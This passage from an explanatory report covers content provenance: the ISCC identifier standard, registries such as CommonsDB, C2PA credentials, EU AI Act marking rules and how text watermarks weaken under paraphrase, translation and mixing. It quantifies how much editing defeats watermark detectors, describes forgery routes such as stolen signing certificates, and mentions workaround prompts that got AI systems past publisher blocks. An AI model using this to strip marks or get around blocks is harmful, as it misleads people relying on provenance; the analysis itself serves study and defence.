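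SimHash can also give some pieces more weight than others, so that an unusual phrase counts for more than "according to the", whereas basic MinHash records only whether a piece is present. StandICT.eu, an EU project that supports work on standards, reports in *CD ballot initiated for the International Standard Content Code, ISO/CD 24138* that the ISCC uses both kinds of similarity hash alongside a cryptographic hash.

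### Pictures and sound

For pictures, sound and video, designers use a *perceptual hash*, a similarity hash of what a person would see or hear. According to the ISCC's draft specification, the software for its image code turns the picture the right way up, crops borders of a single colour, converts the rest to greyscale and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. It then applies a *discrete cosine transform*, which describes the picture as a mixture of broad and fine patterns of light and dark. Methods of this type compare the strength of each broad pattern with the median and write a 1 if it is above and a 0 if below. Resizing a photograph or saving it at lower quality mostly affects the fine patterns, so few bits change.

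In *Content ARCs*, a proposal for licensing creative work to AI developers, Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025) object that this method is decades old, that it cannot distinguish images with small differences, and that 64 bits are too few to avoid chance matches among trillions of items. They say that two longer hashes of this type, PhotoDNA (144 bits, used mainly to identify images of child sexual abuse) and PDQ (256 bits), still produce false matches when someone manipulates a picture slightly.

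They prefer identifiers from trained neural networks, which Collomosse has built for Adobe. Adobe trains its network on altered versions of the same picture, so that it gives nearly the same code after a change of size, format or quality, but a different code after an edit that changes what the picture shows. A doctored photograph should therefore not inherit the original's record. Word-run similarity offers no such protection, because the switch from Monday to Tuesday barely changes the score of a long article.

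For sound, the ISCC starts from the output of Chromaprint, an open-source program that summarises how a recording's energy is spread over the notes of the musical scale as it plays. Pan's *ISCC-UNIT Content-Code Audio* requires the resulting code to withstand conversion between audio formats. For video, the ISCC uses MPEG-7, an older standard that describes each frame with 380 numbers. According to the ISCC's draft, the software takes five frames a second, adds up each of the 380 numbers over the whole video, and hashes the totals based on which are largest rather than on their exact values.

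Perceptual hashes work well for pictures and recordings because software can still recognise the content after the usual changes, such as compression and resizing. They are less suited to text, where people often change the words themselves.

### Codes for meaning

A semantic identifier relies on a neural network trained to turn passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, called *embeddings*. The ISCC project's software, described in *Semantic Text-Code*, splits a text into overlapping chunks of up to 127 tokens, or about 95 words, and computes an embedding for each. It combines the embeddings into one list and reduces each number to a single bit, which gives a code of up to 256 bits. Software can compare two codes by Hamming distance.

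The project's main selling point is matching texts across translations. A German version of an English paragraph shares almost no word runs with the original, so its Jaccard similarity is close to zero, but the two semantic codes should be nearly the same. If the reporter had the water board story translated into Spanish, a semantic code might find the Spanish version, while an ordinary text code would not. The network handles dozens of languages, although the project warns that results vary between language pairs and that texts of a few words may not get reliable codes.

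Similarity of meaning is also weaker evidence of copying than similarity of wording. A rival reporter who read the same minutes and interviewed the same officials could write a story with a nearby code without having seen the original article, but the two stories would rarely share long runs of words.

Semantic identifiers also pose a practical problem because they depend on one particular network, in this case a file of about 450 MB, whereas any programmer can implement an exact hash or a MinHash from a short description. Codes from different networks cannot be compared. The ISCC project calls its semantic code a proof of concept and warns that new releases before version 1.0 may be incompatible with earlier ones. A registry that upgraded to an incompatible release would have to recompute all its codes, which requires access to the original texts.

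Balan and colleagues argue that identifiers need open standards so that strangers can compare results, but the best methods now depend on trained networks, which are hard to standardize and go out of date quickly. They expect companies to settle on whichever open-source networks become popular, creating separate groups of compatible systems.

### The International Standard Content Code, unit by unit

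The ISCC combines several of these methods in one identifier. ISO published it in May 2024 as ISO 24138, according to NISO's *Introducing the Newest ISO Identifier Standard* (2024), by the chair of the ISO subcommittee responsible. The full code is a sequence of shorter codes, called units, each computed by its own algorithm.

| Unit | What the software reads | Method | What a match suggests | Status |
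|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Code | Title, description and other metadata | Similarity hash | Similar descriptions | Standard |
| Text-Code | Plain text | MinHash | Nearly the same wording | Standard |
| Image-Code | Pixels | Perceptual hash | Nearly the same picture | Standard |
| Audio-Code | Chromaprint data | Similarity hash | Nearly the same sound | Standard |
| Video-Code | MPEG-7 frame descriptions | Similarity hash | Nearly the same video | Standard |
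| Mixed-Code | Codes of at least two parts of a multimedia file | Similarity hash | Nearly the same combination | Standard |
| Data-Code | The file's bytes | MinHash | Nearly the same file data | Standard |
| Instance-Code | The file's bytes | Exact hash | Identical files | Standard |
| Semantic-Code | Text or image | Learned embedding | Similar meaning | Experimental |

The standard leaves room for the semantic unit but doesn't define it. Pan's *ISCC Structure and Format*, a draft that fed into the ISO text, reserves a place for it in the numbering scheme but notes that the first edition has no algorithm for it. The project's semantic codes for text are separate experiments outside the ISO standard, as are those for pictures, according to ISCC's *Semantic Image-Code*. So an organisation that adopts ISO 24138 today can match exact and near copies, but has no standard way to find a rewritten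 or translated text.

Each unit usually has 64 bits. A full code must include the Data-Code and Instance-Code, and the other units are optional. A typical code also has a Meta-Code and one content unit, for a total of 256 bits. A short header records the type, version and length. With the header, the typical code is written as the prefix "ISCC:" followed by 55 letters and digits.

The Text-Code matters most for the reporter. In Pan's *ISCC-UNIT Content-Code Text*, the software deletes all spaces, punctuation and accents, converts the rest to lower case and slides a window of 13 characters along it, one character at a time. It then hashes each window and applies MinHash. Because punctuation is deleted, correcting a comma does not change the code. The Monday sentence becomes a string of 39 letters with 27 windows, and the Tuesday sentence 40 letters with 28. They share 12 of 43 distinct windows,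 a similarity of 28%, close to the one third that three-word runs gave.

Anyone can compute a Text-Code, but the software needs plain text, and the standard does not specify how to extract it from a web page or PDF. One program might include photo captions or a cookie notice that another leaves out, and the two would compute different Text-Codes for the same page. Pan's draft advises organisations that want matching results to use the same extraction tool.

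The Data-Code and Instance-Code are computed from a file's bytes, regardless of what the content means. The Data-Code splits the bytes into chunks of varying size and applies MinHash to them, so files that differ slightly get identical or similar codes. In *ISCC-UNIT Instance-Code*, Pan defines the Instance-Code as a checksum for any kind of data, which matches only when the files are the same.

Comparing the units separately can reveal what happened to a file. If the newspaper converts the article from a Word document to a PDF, the Text-Code should stay the same while the Data-Code and Instance-Code change completely. If someone edits only the caption embedded in a large photo file, the Image-Code stays the same, the Data-Code barely changes and the Instance-Code changes. If only the Meta-Code matches, the two works may just have the same title.

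The standard has limits that its advocates don't always stress. ISO distinguishes the ISCC from *content recognition systems*, which mainly recognise content at a fine-grained level, such as a short clip inside a longer video. It also states that the code implies nothing about ownership and that the standard doesn't cover how to register codes. ISO leaves linking a code to an author to registries.

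### From a code to a signed declaration

Suppose a museum has scanned a harbour photograph from 1905 and registered it. Years later a schoolbook editor finds a smaller copy on a blog, with no caption or credit, and wants to know whether the book may use it. The search could go like this:

1. The editor uploads the blog's file, and the software computes its ISCC. The Instance-Code matches nothing in the registry, because the blog's copy is a different file from the museum's scan.
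2. The registry looks for the nearest Image-Codes. The museum's entry differs from the query at three of 64 bits, and the next nearest differs at 14.
3. The software checks the closest candidates more carefully. Adobe's system passes each pair to a second neural network, and Collomosse and Parsons call this step essential for excluding false matches at scale.
4. The entry leads to the museum's declaration, which states that the photograph is in the public domain. The software checks the digital signature and shows who signed the declaration and when.

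The second step is quick even in a very large registry. If the registry accepts up to three differing bits, it can divide every 64-bit code into four blocks of 16. Three differences can affect at most three blocks, so at least one block must match exactly, and the software only has to compare the query with entries that share a block with it. In a registry with a billion evenly spread codes, that means about 61,000 comparisons instead of a billion.

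The last step gives the editor the name, date and licence. Without it, the editor would have only a string of letters and perhaps a second copy of the photograph. DW Innovation describes declarations that organisations sign with certificates under eIDAS, the EU's rules on electronic identity. The signature ties a statement to an identifiable legal body, which helps the editor decide whom to believe, though the museum may still be wrong about copyright.

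A declaration can also carry a licence, the author's account of how much AI contributed, or a refusal to allow AI training. The refusal is a large part of the appeal for publishers. A website can use robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may collect which pages, but Balan and colleagues point out that the file doesn't travel with copies of the content. According to DW Innovation, Project Sentinel, run by the AI company Miso, found that workaround prompts could retrieve articles through third parties 90% of the time, even when publishers had blocked AI crawlers.

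With a registry, a developer could compute a code for the aggregator's copy of the water board story and find the newspaper's refusal, even though the newspaper never dealt with the aggregator. DW Innovation calls such declarations the only durable way for publishers to signal their terms. The refusal lasts, but it has an effect only if the developer looks it up and respects it. Nothing technical stops a developer who ignores robots.txt from ignoring a registry too, so the benefit depends on law, contracts or goodwill.

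### Registries in operation

The clearest working example of the open approach is CommonsDB, a prototype registry of works in the public domain or under open licences. The European Commission funds it, and the think tank Open Future leads it with partners including Liccium and the Europeana Foundation, which runs Europe's shared digital collection of museum, library and archive material. Participating institutions compute ISCCs for their items and submit signed declarations. Anyone can upload a file to check for a matching declaration. By May 2026 the registry held more than 1.75 million declarations from Europeana and Wikimedia Sweden, according to DW Innovation, and was aiming for 5 million by the middle of the year.

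That is good evidence that institutions can produce and sign declarations in bulk, but weaker evidence for the wider plan, because works that anyone may use are the easy case. The institutions have little reason to dispute who owns them, and nobody loses money if a search fails. A registry of newspaper articles would have to deal with syndicated copies, freelancers' rights and rival claims to the same text.

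The technique also works in commercial matching systems. YouTube's Content ID has compared uploaded videos with reference files from rights holders since 2007, and it lets an owner block a matching video or collect its advertising revenue. YouTube holds the reference files, runs the comparison and controls the uploads, so it can act on a match immediately. However, Content ID lacks the openness that DW Innovation values. Outsiders cannot compute a Content ID code for a video or search the reference files, and the system covers only what people upload to YouTube.

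Adobe's system for Firefly has a similar advantage, since Adobe makes the images and can register each one as it appears. A newspaper cannot register copies of its articles as they appear on other people's sites, and someone who finds an unlabelled text may not know which registry to search. Collomosse and Parsons consider a single repository for all the world's images impractical, and propose many independent ones with a shared blockchain that directs each query to the right one. DW Innovation favours linked registries that large users can host themselves. The standards work on registries is much less advanced than the work on the code itself. In ISCC's *Enhancement Proposals (IEPs)*, the project's list of design documents, a decentralised registry is at the draft stage and the related short identifier, the ISCC-ID, is still marked "TBD".

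## The case for combining watermarks, identifiers and signed records

Metadata, watermarks and identifiers fail for different reasons, so C2PA, the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice and a group of Microsoft researchers, among others, argue for using them together. *Durable Content Credentials*, from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the C2PA standard, argues that none of the three is durable enough alone, because metadata gets lost, attackers can remove or fake a watermark, and a similarity hash never gives a certain match. OpenAI adds Google's SynthID watermark to its images for this reason. Signed metadata holds more detail, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

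Error rates depend on how the methods are combined. A tool that reports a picture as AI-made whenever either of two tests is positive will miss fewer AI pictures, but if each test has a 1% false positive rate, the tool will flag about 2% of unmarked pictures. Using one test to confirm the other makes false results rarer. If a watermark reader returns a wrong identifier once in a million readings and a hash wrongly matches once in a thousand comparisons, the combination would accept a wrong identifier about once in a billion readings, provided the errors are independent.

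### Durable Content Credentials

*Content Credentials* is C2PA's name for its signed metadata. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes each record, called a *manifest*, as a set of statements about a file together with a signature. For a newly generated picture, the manifest must give the time, the name of the tool, and a code meaning that a trained model made it. If someone retouches the picture by hand, the editing software can add a new manifest that refers to the original and labels the change as a human edit. Each manifest must also contain exactly one *hard binding*, an exact hash that ties it to the file. Software can store the manifest inside the file or elsewhere, such as on a server.

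Storing a copy elsewhere makes the credential "durable", because software can find the manifest again after the file has lost it. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, the software creates a durable credential as follows:

1. It embeds a watermark containing a short identifier and an indication of where to find the manifest.
2. It computes a similarity hash of the content.
3. It adds the identifier and the hash to the manifest, next to the information about the content's origin.
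4. It signs the manifest, inserts it into the file and stores a copy remotely.

The watermark has to come first because it changes the pixels, which would break a hard binding computed earlier.

Suppose the newspaper illustrates the water board story with an AI-generated picture of a treatment plant. If the manifest is still in the file, a reader's software only has to check the signature and the hard binding. If a platform has stripped the manifest, the software reads the identifier from the watermark and uses it to retrieve a single record from the store. It then compares the similarity hash in the record with a hash of the reader's copy, in case it misread the identifier or a forger copied the watermark from another picture. Finally, it checks the signature on the stored record.

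If the watermark is also missing, the software can still search the store for similar hashes, as the schoolbook editor did with the harbour photograph, and list candidates to check.

An exact lookup is possible only because the watermark contains an identifier. The text watermarks from Anthropic and OpenAI identify only the company's model, so there is no individual record to retrieve. An identifier also needs enough bits that a misread one is unlikely to match another record. If a store holds a billion records with random 32-bit identifiers, a badly misread identifier would lead to somebody else's record about 23% of the time. With 64 bits, the chance falls to about one in 18 billion.

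Remote storage doesn't suit everyone. The Initiative gives the example of a photojournalist who, for privacy reasons, wants no record of their pictures on any server. The photojournalist would have to keep the manifest attached from the camera to the publisher.

### Microsoft's sixty combinations

Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, has examined how much confidence each combination of results supports. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) considered images, audio and video that a company generates and signs in a secure cloud service. They assumed that the company uses signed metadata, watermarks and similarity hashes, and keeps databases linking all three. They listed what a checker might find after edits, attacks and technical faults. The attached manifest may match the file, fail to match it or be missing. The watermark and the hash can each give five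 results, including no response from the service. They left out some pairings, which left 60 combinations.

Only 20 of the 60 combinations support high confidence. In 16 of these, the file has a valid manifest whose exact hash matches. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches. No combination reaches high confidence through a similarity hash alone.

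These figures are not a success rate, because Young and colleagues did not estimate how often each combination occurs. They expect most files to have no provenance information until more companies adopt C2PA. "High confidence" means only that the file is an exact copy of what the signer signed and that nobody has altered the signer's statements, which may still be false.

This standard excludes screenshots, one of the cases durable credentials are meant to handle. A screenshot is a new file, so its exact hash cannot match. Its watermark may still lead to the right record, but Young and colleagues would rate the result as low confidence even if the similarity hash agrees, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing that hash. The Content Authenticity Initiative accepts a similarity match in this case. Its looser rule is more useful to a reader who wants to know where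 a picture came from, but Microsoft's stricter rule is safer for an editor who needs to know whether anyone has altered it.

An exact hash match is equally good evidence however the software found the record, so one of Microsoft's ratings seems too cautious. If a similarity search leads to a stored manifest whose exact hash matches the file, Young and colleagues still call the result only a possible match and want a person to review it.

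### When the layers disagree

When several methods are used together, they can contradict each other. Suppose someone replaces the manifest on a picture with one from another file. The new manifest fails the hash check, while the watermark leads to the original record, which passes. Young and colleagues trust the original record, so the attack fails. In a harder case, the identifier in the watermark matches no record in the registry, but a similarity search of the same registry finds one. The record can't be both present and absent, so Young and colleagues suspect that someone has replaced both the manifest and the watermark, and they give the match their lowest confidence rating.

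Microsoft's procedure checks exact hashes and signatures before watermarks, and watermarks before similarity hashes. This order works badly if a forger controls the signature. For example, a forger could take a screenshot of an AI-generated picture and sign it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. The signature would be valid, and the hash would match because the forger computed it from the screenshot. The procedure would then stop without reading the watermark, which may have survived the screenshot and would lead to the AI generator's record. Young and colleagues list 60 combinations as examples rather than a complete list, and none pairs a valid manifest with a watermark that leads to a different file's record. They suggest other defences, such as updating the list of trusted signers and showing when a signature comes from an insecure device. Reading the watermark every time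 would also catch this forgery, unless the forger had removed the watermark.

The layers can also mislead when they all agree. Young and colleagues describe someone who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly signs and watermarks the result as AI-edited. If a checking service then displays only "AI-generated or modified", the real photograph looks fake. They propose showing which part of the picture changed, along with a thumbnail of the original. Both come from the manifest, so a service that only detects watermarks could not show them.

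Using several methods can be worthwhile even when their results contradict each other. An investigator who could check only a manifest would have no sign that someone had replaced it, but a conflicting watermark would be a reason to look further. Young and colleagues recommend, however, that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to forensic investigators. They acknowledge the drawback that, as credentials become common, people may distrust genuine material that has none, such as a witness's video of human rights abuses.

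### The EU's two layers

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that their systems' outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article doesn't specify a technique.

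The Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 gives the details. Six independent experts led the drafting, and companies can choose whether to sign, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the Code adequate. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, show that their own measures are good enough.

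The Code usually pairs signed metadata with a watermark because, according to its drafters, no single technique currently meets all four requirements. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two exceptions where one layer is enough. The first is AI built into a closed, technically controlled physical product, and the second is free-form text, which cannot carry metadata and needs a watermark only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

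The rules take effect in stages. Systems that came onto the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older systems had until 2 December 2026. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detection interoperable, so that someone with an unlabelled file doesn't have to try every provider's detector in turn. Freshfields lists four ways to do this:

- a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector
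- a publicly readable signpost in the content that identifies the detector to use
- a detector shared by a group of signatories
- another solution that works comparably well.

### How fingerprinting became optional

In the Code, "fingerprinting" means keeping identifiers of a provider's outputs for later checks, and "logging" means keeping the outputs themselves. The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025) required signatories to set up one or the other "where necessary to address deficiencies in the marking techniques". The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) made this a measure signatories "may implement", and it remained optional in the final Code.

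| | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Multiple | At least two | At least two, with the two exceptions |
| Watermark in short text | Required | Not required for very short text | Not required under 200 tokens |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Required where necessary | Optional | Optional |

The second draft also told signatories to consider privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of operating at scale before adopting either method, and stated that the measure created no general commitment to keep users' prompts. The chairs said they had made parts of the first draft voluntary where these went beyond the Act. They did not say whether fingerprinting was one of those parts, but it would fit their explanation, because the Act requires providers to *mark* outputs and computing an identifier leaves the output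 unchanged.

The Portuguese law firm PLMJ reports that the final Code treats fingerprinting and logging as insufficient on their own to meet the Act's four requirements. It considers fingerprinting more suitable for sound and pictures, and logging more suitable for text. Microsoft also gives similarity hashes a supporting role, partly because large databases are expensive to run.

### Plain text has the fewest layers

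The main weakness of the layered approach is plain text, which people can copy and reword more easily than any other material. A picture can have all three layers, but a chatbot's answer usually keeps only its watermark when someone copies it, and that watermark doesn't link to a stored record. Identifiers and logs are optional, so they help only if the provider chose to keep them.

The Code does not require providers to watermark answers shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, so a 120-word answer from model A to the resident about the lead tests might not have a watermark either. Even just above the threshold, detection is far from certain, as OpenAI's results for 200-token passages showed.

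Young and colleagues, who support layering, left text out of their analysis because metadata works only in formats such as PDFs and Office documents, and because watermark detection can have high error rates, particularly in short or paraphrased text. According to PLMJ, the final Code treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable mechanisms and restricts access to specialists.

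One response is to put text in a format that can hold a manifest, such as PDF. The newspaper could publish a signed PDF, and readers could check that nobody had changed it. For plain text, the European Commission's second draft encourages providers to let users download a signed certificate containing the text and its AI origin. The first draft had required this. A certificate helps someone who wants to prove that an AI system wrote a text, but the resident has little reason to send one to the newsletter's editor.

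Providers could also keep identifiers of their answers as a second layer, which would take little storage. A 256-bit code takes up 32 bytes, so a provider giving a billion answers a day would need 32 gigabytes for each day's codes, not counting any extra codes for separate passages. Searching the codes and keeping them secure would cost more, and the privacy concerns would remain.

The benefit of combining these methods would depend on whether the identifier survives when the watermark doesn't. With pictures, the methods often fail separately, because a screenshot removes the signed record but usually leaves the watermark readable. With text, a thorough paraphrase could defeat both the watermark and the identifier, because both depend on the wording.

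## Whether a watermark survives paraphrase

A text watermark weakens faster than the text changes. In most schemes, the words that the key favours at each position depend on the few tokens before it. If someone changes one word in a chatbot's answer, the detector therefore loses the score for that word and gets meaningless scores for the next few unchanged words.

Suppose each score depends on a token and the h tokens before it, and someone replaces a share r of the tokens at random. A score survives only if all h + 1 tokens behind it are still in place, so the share of scores that survive is roughly

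s = (1 − r)^(h+1)

In the published version of SynthID-Text, each token's score depends on that token and the four before it. Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 0.9^5, or 59%, of the scores intact, and replacing 25% leaves 24%. The other scores become random, like those of unmarked text, and only add noise.

In a text of T tokens, the signal grows with s × T and the noise with √T, so the z-score grows with s√T. If a quarter of the signal survives, the detector needs about sixteen times as much text to reach the same z-score. For example, a 200-token passage with a green-list watermark and 130 green tokens has a z-score of 4.2. If the scheme looked back four tokens and an editor replaced a quarter of the tokens, the expected number of green tokens would drop to about 107 and the z-score to 1.0, a score that about one in six unmarked passages would reach. The detector would then need about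 3,550 tokens, or about 2,700 words, to reach the original z-score.

The table gives the share of scores that survive and, in brackets, how many times as much text the detector then needs.

| Tokens replaced | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% (1.2) | 81% (1.5) | 59% (2.9) |
| 25% | 75% (1.8) | 56% (3.2) | 24% (18) |
| 50% | 50% (4) | 25% (16) | 3% (about 1,000) |

A watermark survives paraphrase better when it depends on fewer preceding tokens (a smaller h), but a scheme with h = 0 favours the same words everywhere. That skews the model's vocabulary, and an outsider with enough output can work out which words are favoured, so designers have to compromise on h.

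The formula assumes scattered changes, but people often edit in patches. If the resident rewrites 50 consecutive tokens of a 200-token answer, the detector loses those 50 scores and the next four, so 73% of the scores survive instead of the 24% the formula predicts. Scattering the same number of changes through the answer would damage the watermark more.

### textGrain after editing

On unedited text, OpenAI's detector found textGrain in about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and did worse on mathematics, as Rijo reports. OpenAI also tested 400-token texts after replacing some of the words with synonyms, again at a target false positive rate of 1%. Fan gives the results:

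| Words replaced with synonyms | Detected |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

These rates give a rough estimate of how much signal survived. A 1% threshold corresponds to a z of 2.3. If z varies from passage to passage with a standard deviation of 1, detection rates of 92%, 66% and 17% imply average z-scores of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4. By this estimate, 73% of the signal survived the lighter edit and 37% the heavier one, compared with 59% and 24% for random replacement in a scheme with h = 4. This difference isn't enough to infer how many preceding tokens textGrain uses, because synonym replacement isn't random and some passages carry a stronger mark than others. To reach 92% detection again after the heavier edit, the detector would need about seven times as much text, or some 3,000 tokens.

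A 17% detection rate makes a positive result much less informative. In the earlier example of 50 watermarked newsletter posts among 10,000, about 8% of flags would be correct, down from nearly 30%.

Editing hurts detection more where the watermark was weak to begin with. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, tested eight watermarking methods on seven tasks at three levels of entropy and found that the methods did not perform consistently across the levels. If textGrain caught 66% of unedited passages in some technical subject, and replacing a quarter of the words again left 37% of the signal, the rate would fall to about 9%. The settings also depend on the language. Li Xiang, textGrain's first author, told Fan that OpenAI's method would work in Chinese, but that the settings tuned on English would need recalibrating.

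Part of the loss comes from the detector, not the watermark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analyse texts of n tokens in which a share n^−p of the scores survives editing and the model's uncertainty shrinks as n^−q. As n grows, textGrain with a fixed number of columns stays detectable if p + q is below 1/2, and Aaronson's rule does if 2p + q is below 1. For prose in which the model's uncertainty is steady, q is 0 and both conditions require p to be below 1/2. This agrees with the z-score calculation, which requires n × s² to keep growing.

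The two schemes differ when a text is both predictable and edited. With p and q both at 0.3, Aaronson's rule remains detectable and textGrain doesn't. But the detector has to look for the few scores that stand out, because adding up the scores fails there for Aaronson's rule too. For textGrain, adding up the scores is enough to reach the limit of 1/2, but it misses more marked texts than necessary. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test that uses the same token scores, doesn't need to know how heavily the text was edited, and lowers the miss rate as fast as possible. Changing the test doesn't change the text, so a provider could apply a better test to answers already in circulation.

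Li Xiang expects textGrain mainly to catch people who paste AI output unchanged, and considers it ineffective against careful rewriting. Anthropic gives no figures for its own watermark, but expects it to disappear if someone replaces every word.

### Earlier evidence that marks outlast paraphrase

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a 2023 follow-up by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They had people and language models rewrite green-list text, then ran the detector on the results. After strong human paraphrasing, the detector could still find the watermark from an average of 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Paraphrasers tend to reuse phrases from the original, and those phrases keep their scores.

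The result is compatible with OpenAI's. A threshold of one in 100,000 is far stricter than 1%, and by the z-score arithmetic the same signal would be detectable at 1% in only about 240 tokens. Green lists can also produce a stronger mark than distortion-free schemes, with somewhat lower text quality. Both sets of results suggest that length is the deciding factor. A reworded 600-word essay may still show a mark, but a 120-word answer about lead tests probably won't once the resident rephrases it.

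In 2024 OpenAI confirmed that it had built a text watermark and detector but had not released them. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, the company said the detector handled small changes well, including paraphrasing, but did poorly with translation or rewriting by another model, and called it "trivial" to get around.

### Marks in the meaning of sentences

A paraphrase changes the words but should keep the meaning, so several research groups have moved the mark from tokens to whole sentences. In these *semantic watermarks*, the model drafts several candidates for its next sentence, and a neural network computes an embedding of each. The software picks a candidate whose embedding lies in a region that depends on the key. A reworded version of the sentence should have nearly the same embedding and so stay in that region.

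SemStamp, an early scheme of this type, uses the previous sentence to choose the region for the next one, much as green lists use the previous tokens. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *AliMark*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts and found that most paraphrases had a different number of sentences, usually because the model had split or merged some. One split changes the context of the next sentence, so the detector looks for that sentence in the wrong region even if its meaning is intact. At a 5% false positive rate, SemStamp's detection rate fell from 91% to 22% after GPT-3.5 paraphrased the text. Randomly deleting a fifth of the sentences instead lowered it to around 50%.

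AliMark removes the dependence on the previous sentence. Its key includes a long secret string of bits, and each sentence of the answer carries the next few. To read a sentence's bits, the software checks which side of several secret dividing planes its embedding falls on. Suppose an answer has seven sentences with four bits each, 28 in all. An unmarked text would match about 14 of them by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.6. A marked text that matched all 28 would have a z of 5.3, and if paraphrasing flipped one bit in five, z would still be 3.2. (The example assumes that embeddings fall on either side of each plane equally often.)

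The detector also tries to undo sentence splits and merges. For a ten-sentence text, it tests the text unchanged, nine versions with two neighbouring sentences joined, and ten versions with one sentence cut in half. It aligns each version with stretches of the secret string, allowing for missing and extra sentences, and keeps the best result. Testing many versions gives unmarked text more chances to match by luck, so the threshold has to account for this. In tests by Li and colleagues, AliMark beat other schemes under most paraphrasing methods, with the largest gains against the strongest paraphrasers.

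Paraphrasers that work on a whole paragraph also reorder its sentences, which makes a bit string harder to line up with the text. *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that schemes with a separate key for each position lose up to 40% of their detection rate when the order changes. Its own scheme uses a single region for the whole answer, so a sentence counts wherever it ends up.

A small change in wording could move a sentence near the region's edge out of the region. SAMARK therefore favours candidates well inside it. For each dividing plane, it scores a candidate as tanh(30c), where c measures how far the sentence lies from the plane. A sentence with c = 0.01 scores 0.29 and one with c = 0.1 scores 0.995, so SAMARK strongly prefers the second, but scores barely rise beyond that distance.

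Huo and colleagues compared five schemes under paragraph-level paraphrasing, at a 1% false positive rate. The last column shows how many tokens the model must generate for each token it delivers, relative to a green list.

| Scheme | Unit it marks | Detected after paraphrase | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Token | 30–70% | 1 |
| SynthID-Text | Token | under 30% | 1 |
| SemStamp | Sentence | 30–70% | 64 |
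| PMark | Sentence | 30–70% | 100 |
| SAMARK | Sentence | up to 90.2% | 47 |

The extra computation comes from the rejected drafts. With four dividing planes, only about one random sentence in sixteen falls on the right side of all of them. At 47 times the usual computation, a 300-token answer requires generating about 14,000 tokens, which would be very expensive for a service that answers billions of questions. The big providers that watermark text all use token-level marks.

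The results also come from the schemes' own designers, and the two teams measured detection at different false positive rates, so their figures don't show which scheme is better. The SAMARK study's measure of text quality may be noisy. It ranked text from SynthID-Text, PMark and SAMARK above unwatermarked text, but SynthID-Text leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average, so there is no obvious reason for it to improve the writing.

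A more basic limitation of semantic watermarks is that they are hard to apply to text whose content is fixed. If rewording a sentence doesn't move it out of its region, rewording can't move it into one either, so the software has to find a candidate with a different meaning. That is easy in a story, but if the only correct reply is that the water board skipped its lead tests for three years, every accurate candidate has much the same embedding. Token-level watermarks have a similar problem with text whose wording is fixed.

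Whether a mark should survive a complete rewrite depends on its purpose. Anthropic argues that if someone has replaced every word, it is debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That makes sense if the mark is meant to show who chose the words. A sentence-level mark is more useful to a newsletter editor who wants to know whether the resident's account of the water board's failings came from a chatbot, because it could still point to model A after the resident had reworded everything.

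### Translation, summaries and mixed text

Translation is the hardest case for a token-level watermark because it replaces almost every token, except perhaps a few names and numbers. An AI translator may also add its own watermark. If someone has Claude translate a ChatGPT answer into Spanish, for example, Anthropic's watermark replaces OpenAI's. Anthropic's detector would correctly identify Claude's wording, but an investigator would be wrong to take that as evidence that the content came from Claude. A semantic watermark could in principle survive translation if its network gave the original and its translation similar embeddings.

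A summary that copies whole passages weakens a watermark mainly by shortening the text. An 800-token answer with 65% green tokens has a z-score of 8.5, while a 200-token extract with the same share of green tokens has a z-score of 4.2, because the z-score grows with the square root of the length. A summary in new words also replaces the watermarked tokens, so very little of the watermark is likely to remain.

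Mixing leaves the marked words intact but dilutes them. Suppose the resident pastes a 200-token answer with 130 green tokens into a 2,000-token article of their own. The pasted passage would score a z of 4.2 by itself, but over the whole article its 30 extra green tokens produce a z of only 1.3. In the 2023 study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested detectors that look for marked spans inside longer documents, which can recover much of the lost signal. Searching many spans also raises the risk of a false positive. A 2,000-token article contains 1,801 overlapping stretches of 200 tokens. If one unmarked stretch in 75,000 reaches a z of 4.2 by chance, the probability that an unmarked article contains at least one such stretch could be as high as 2.4%.

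Rewording the text in a file can weaken a watermark but leaves the file's metadata untouched. Chinese rules, which Fan compares with textGrain, require providers to put their name or code, along with a content number, in the metadata of generated files.

### The argument that no watermark is unremovable

All of these schemes might be steps towards a mark that no rewording can erase. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, published in 2023, Zhang, Edelman, Francati and colleagues argue that such a mark is impossible. They call a watermark *strong* if nobody with limited computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text, and they prove that no strong watermark exists under these conditions:

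1. The detector rarely flags text that someone produced without the key.
2. The person removing the mark can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the original prompt.
3. That person can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the answer good.
4. A feasible number of such changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

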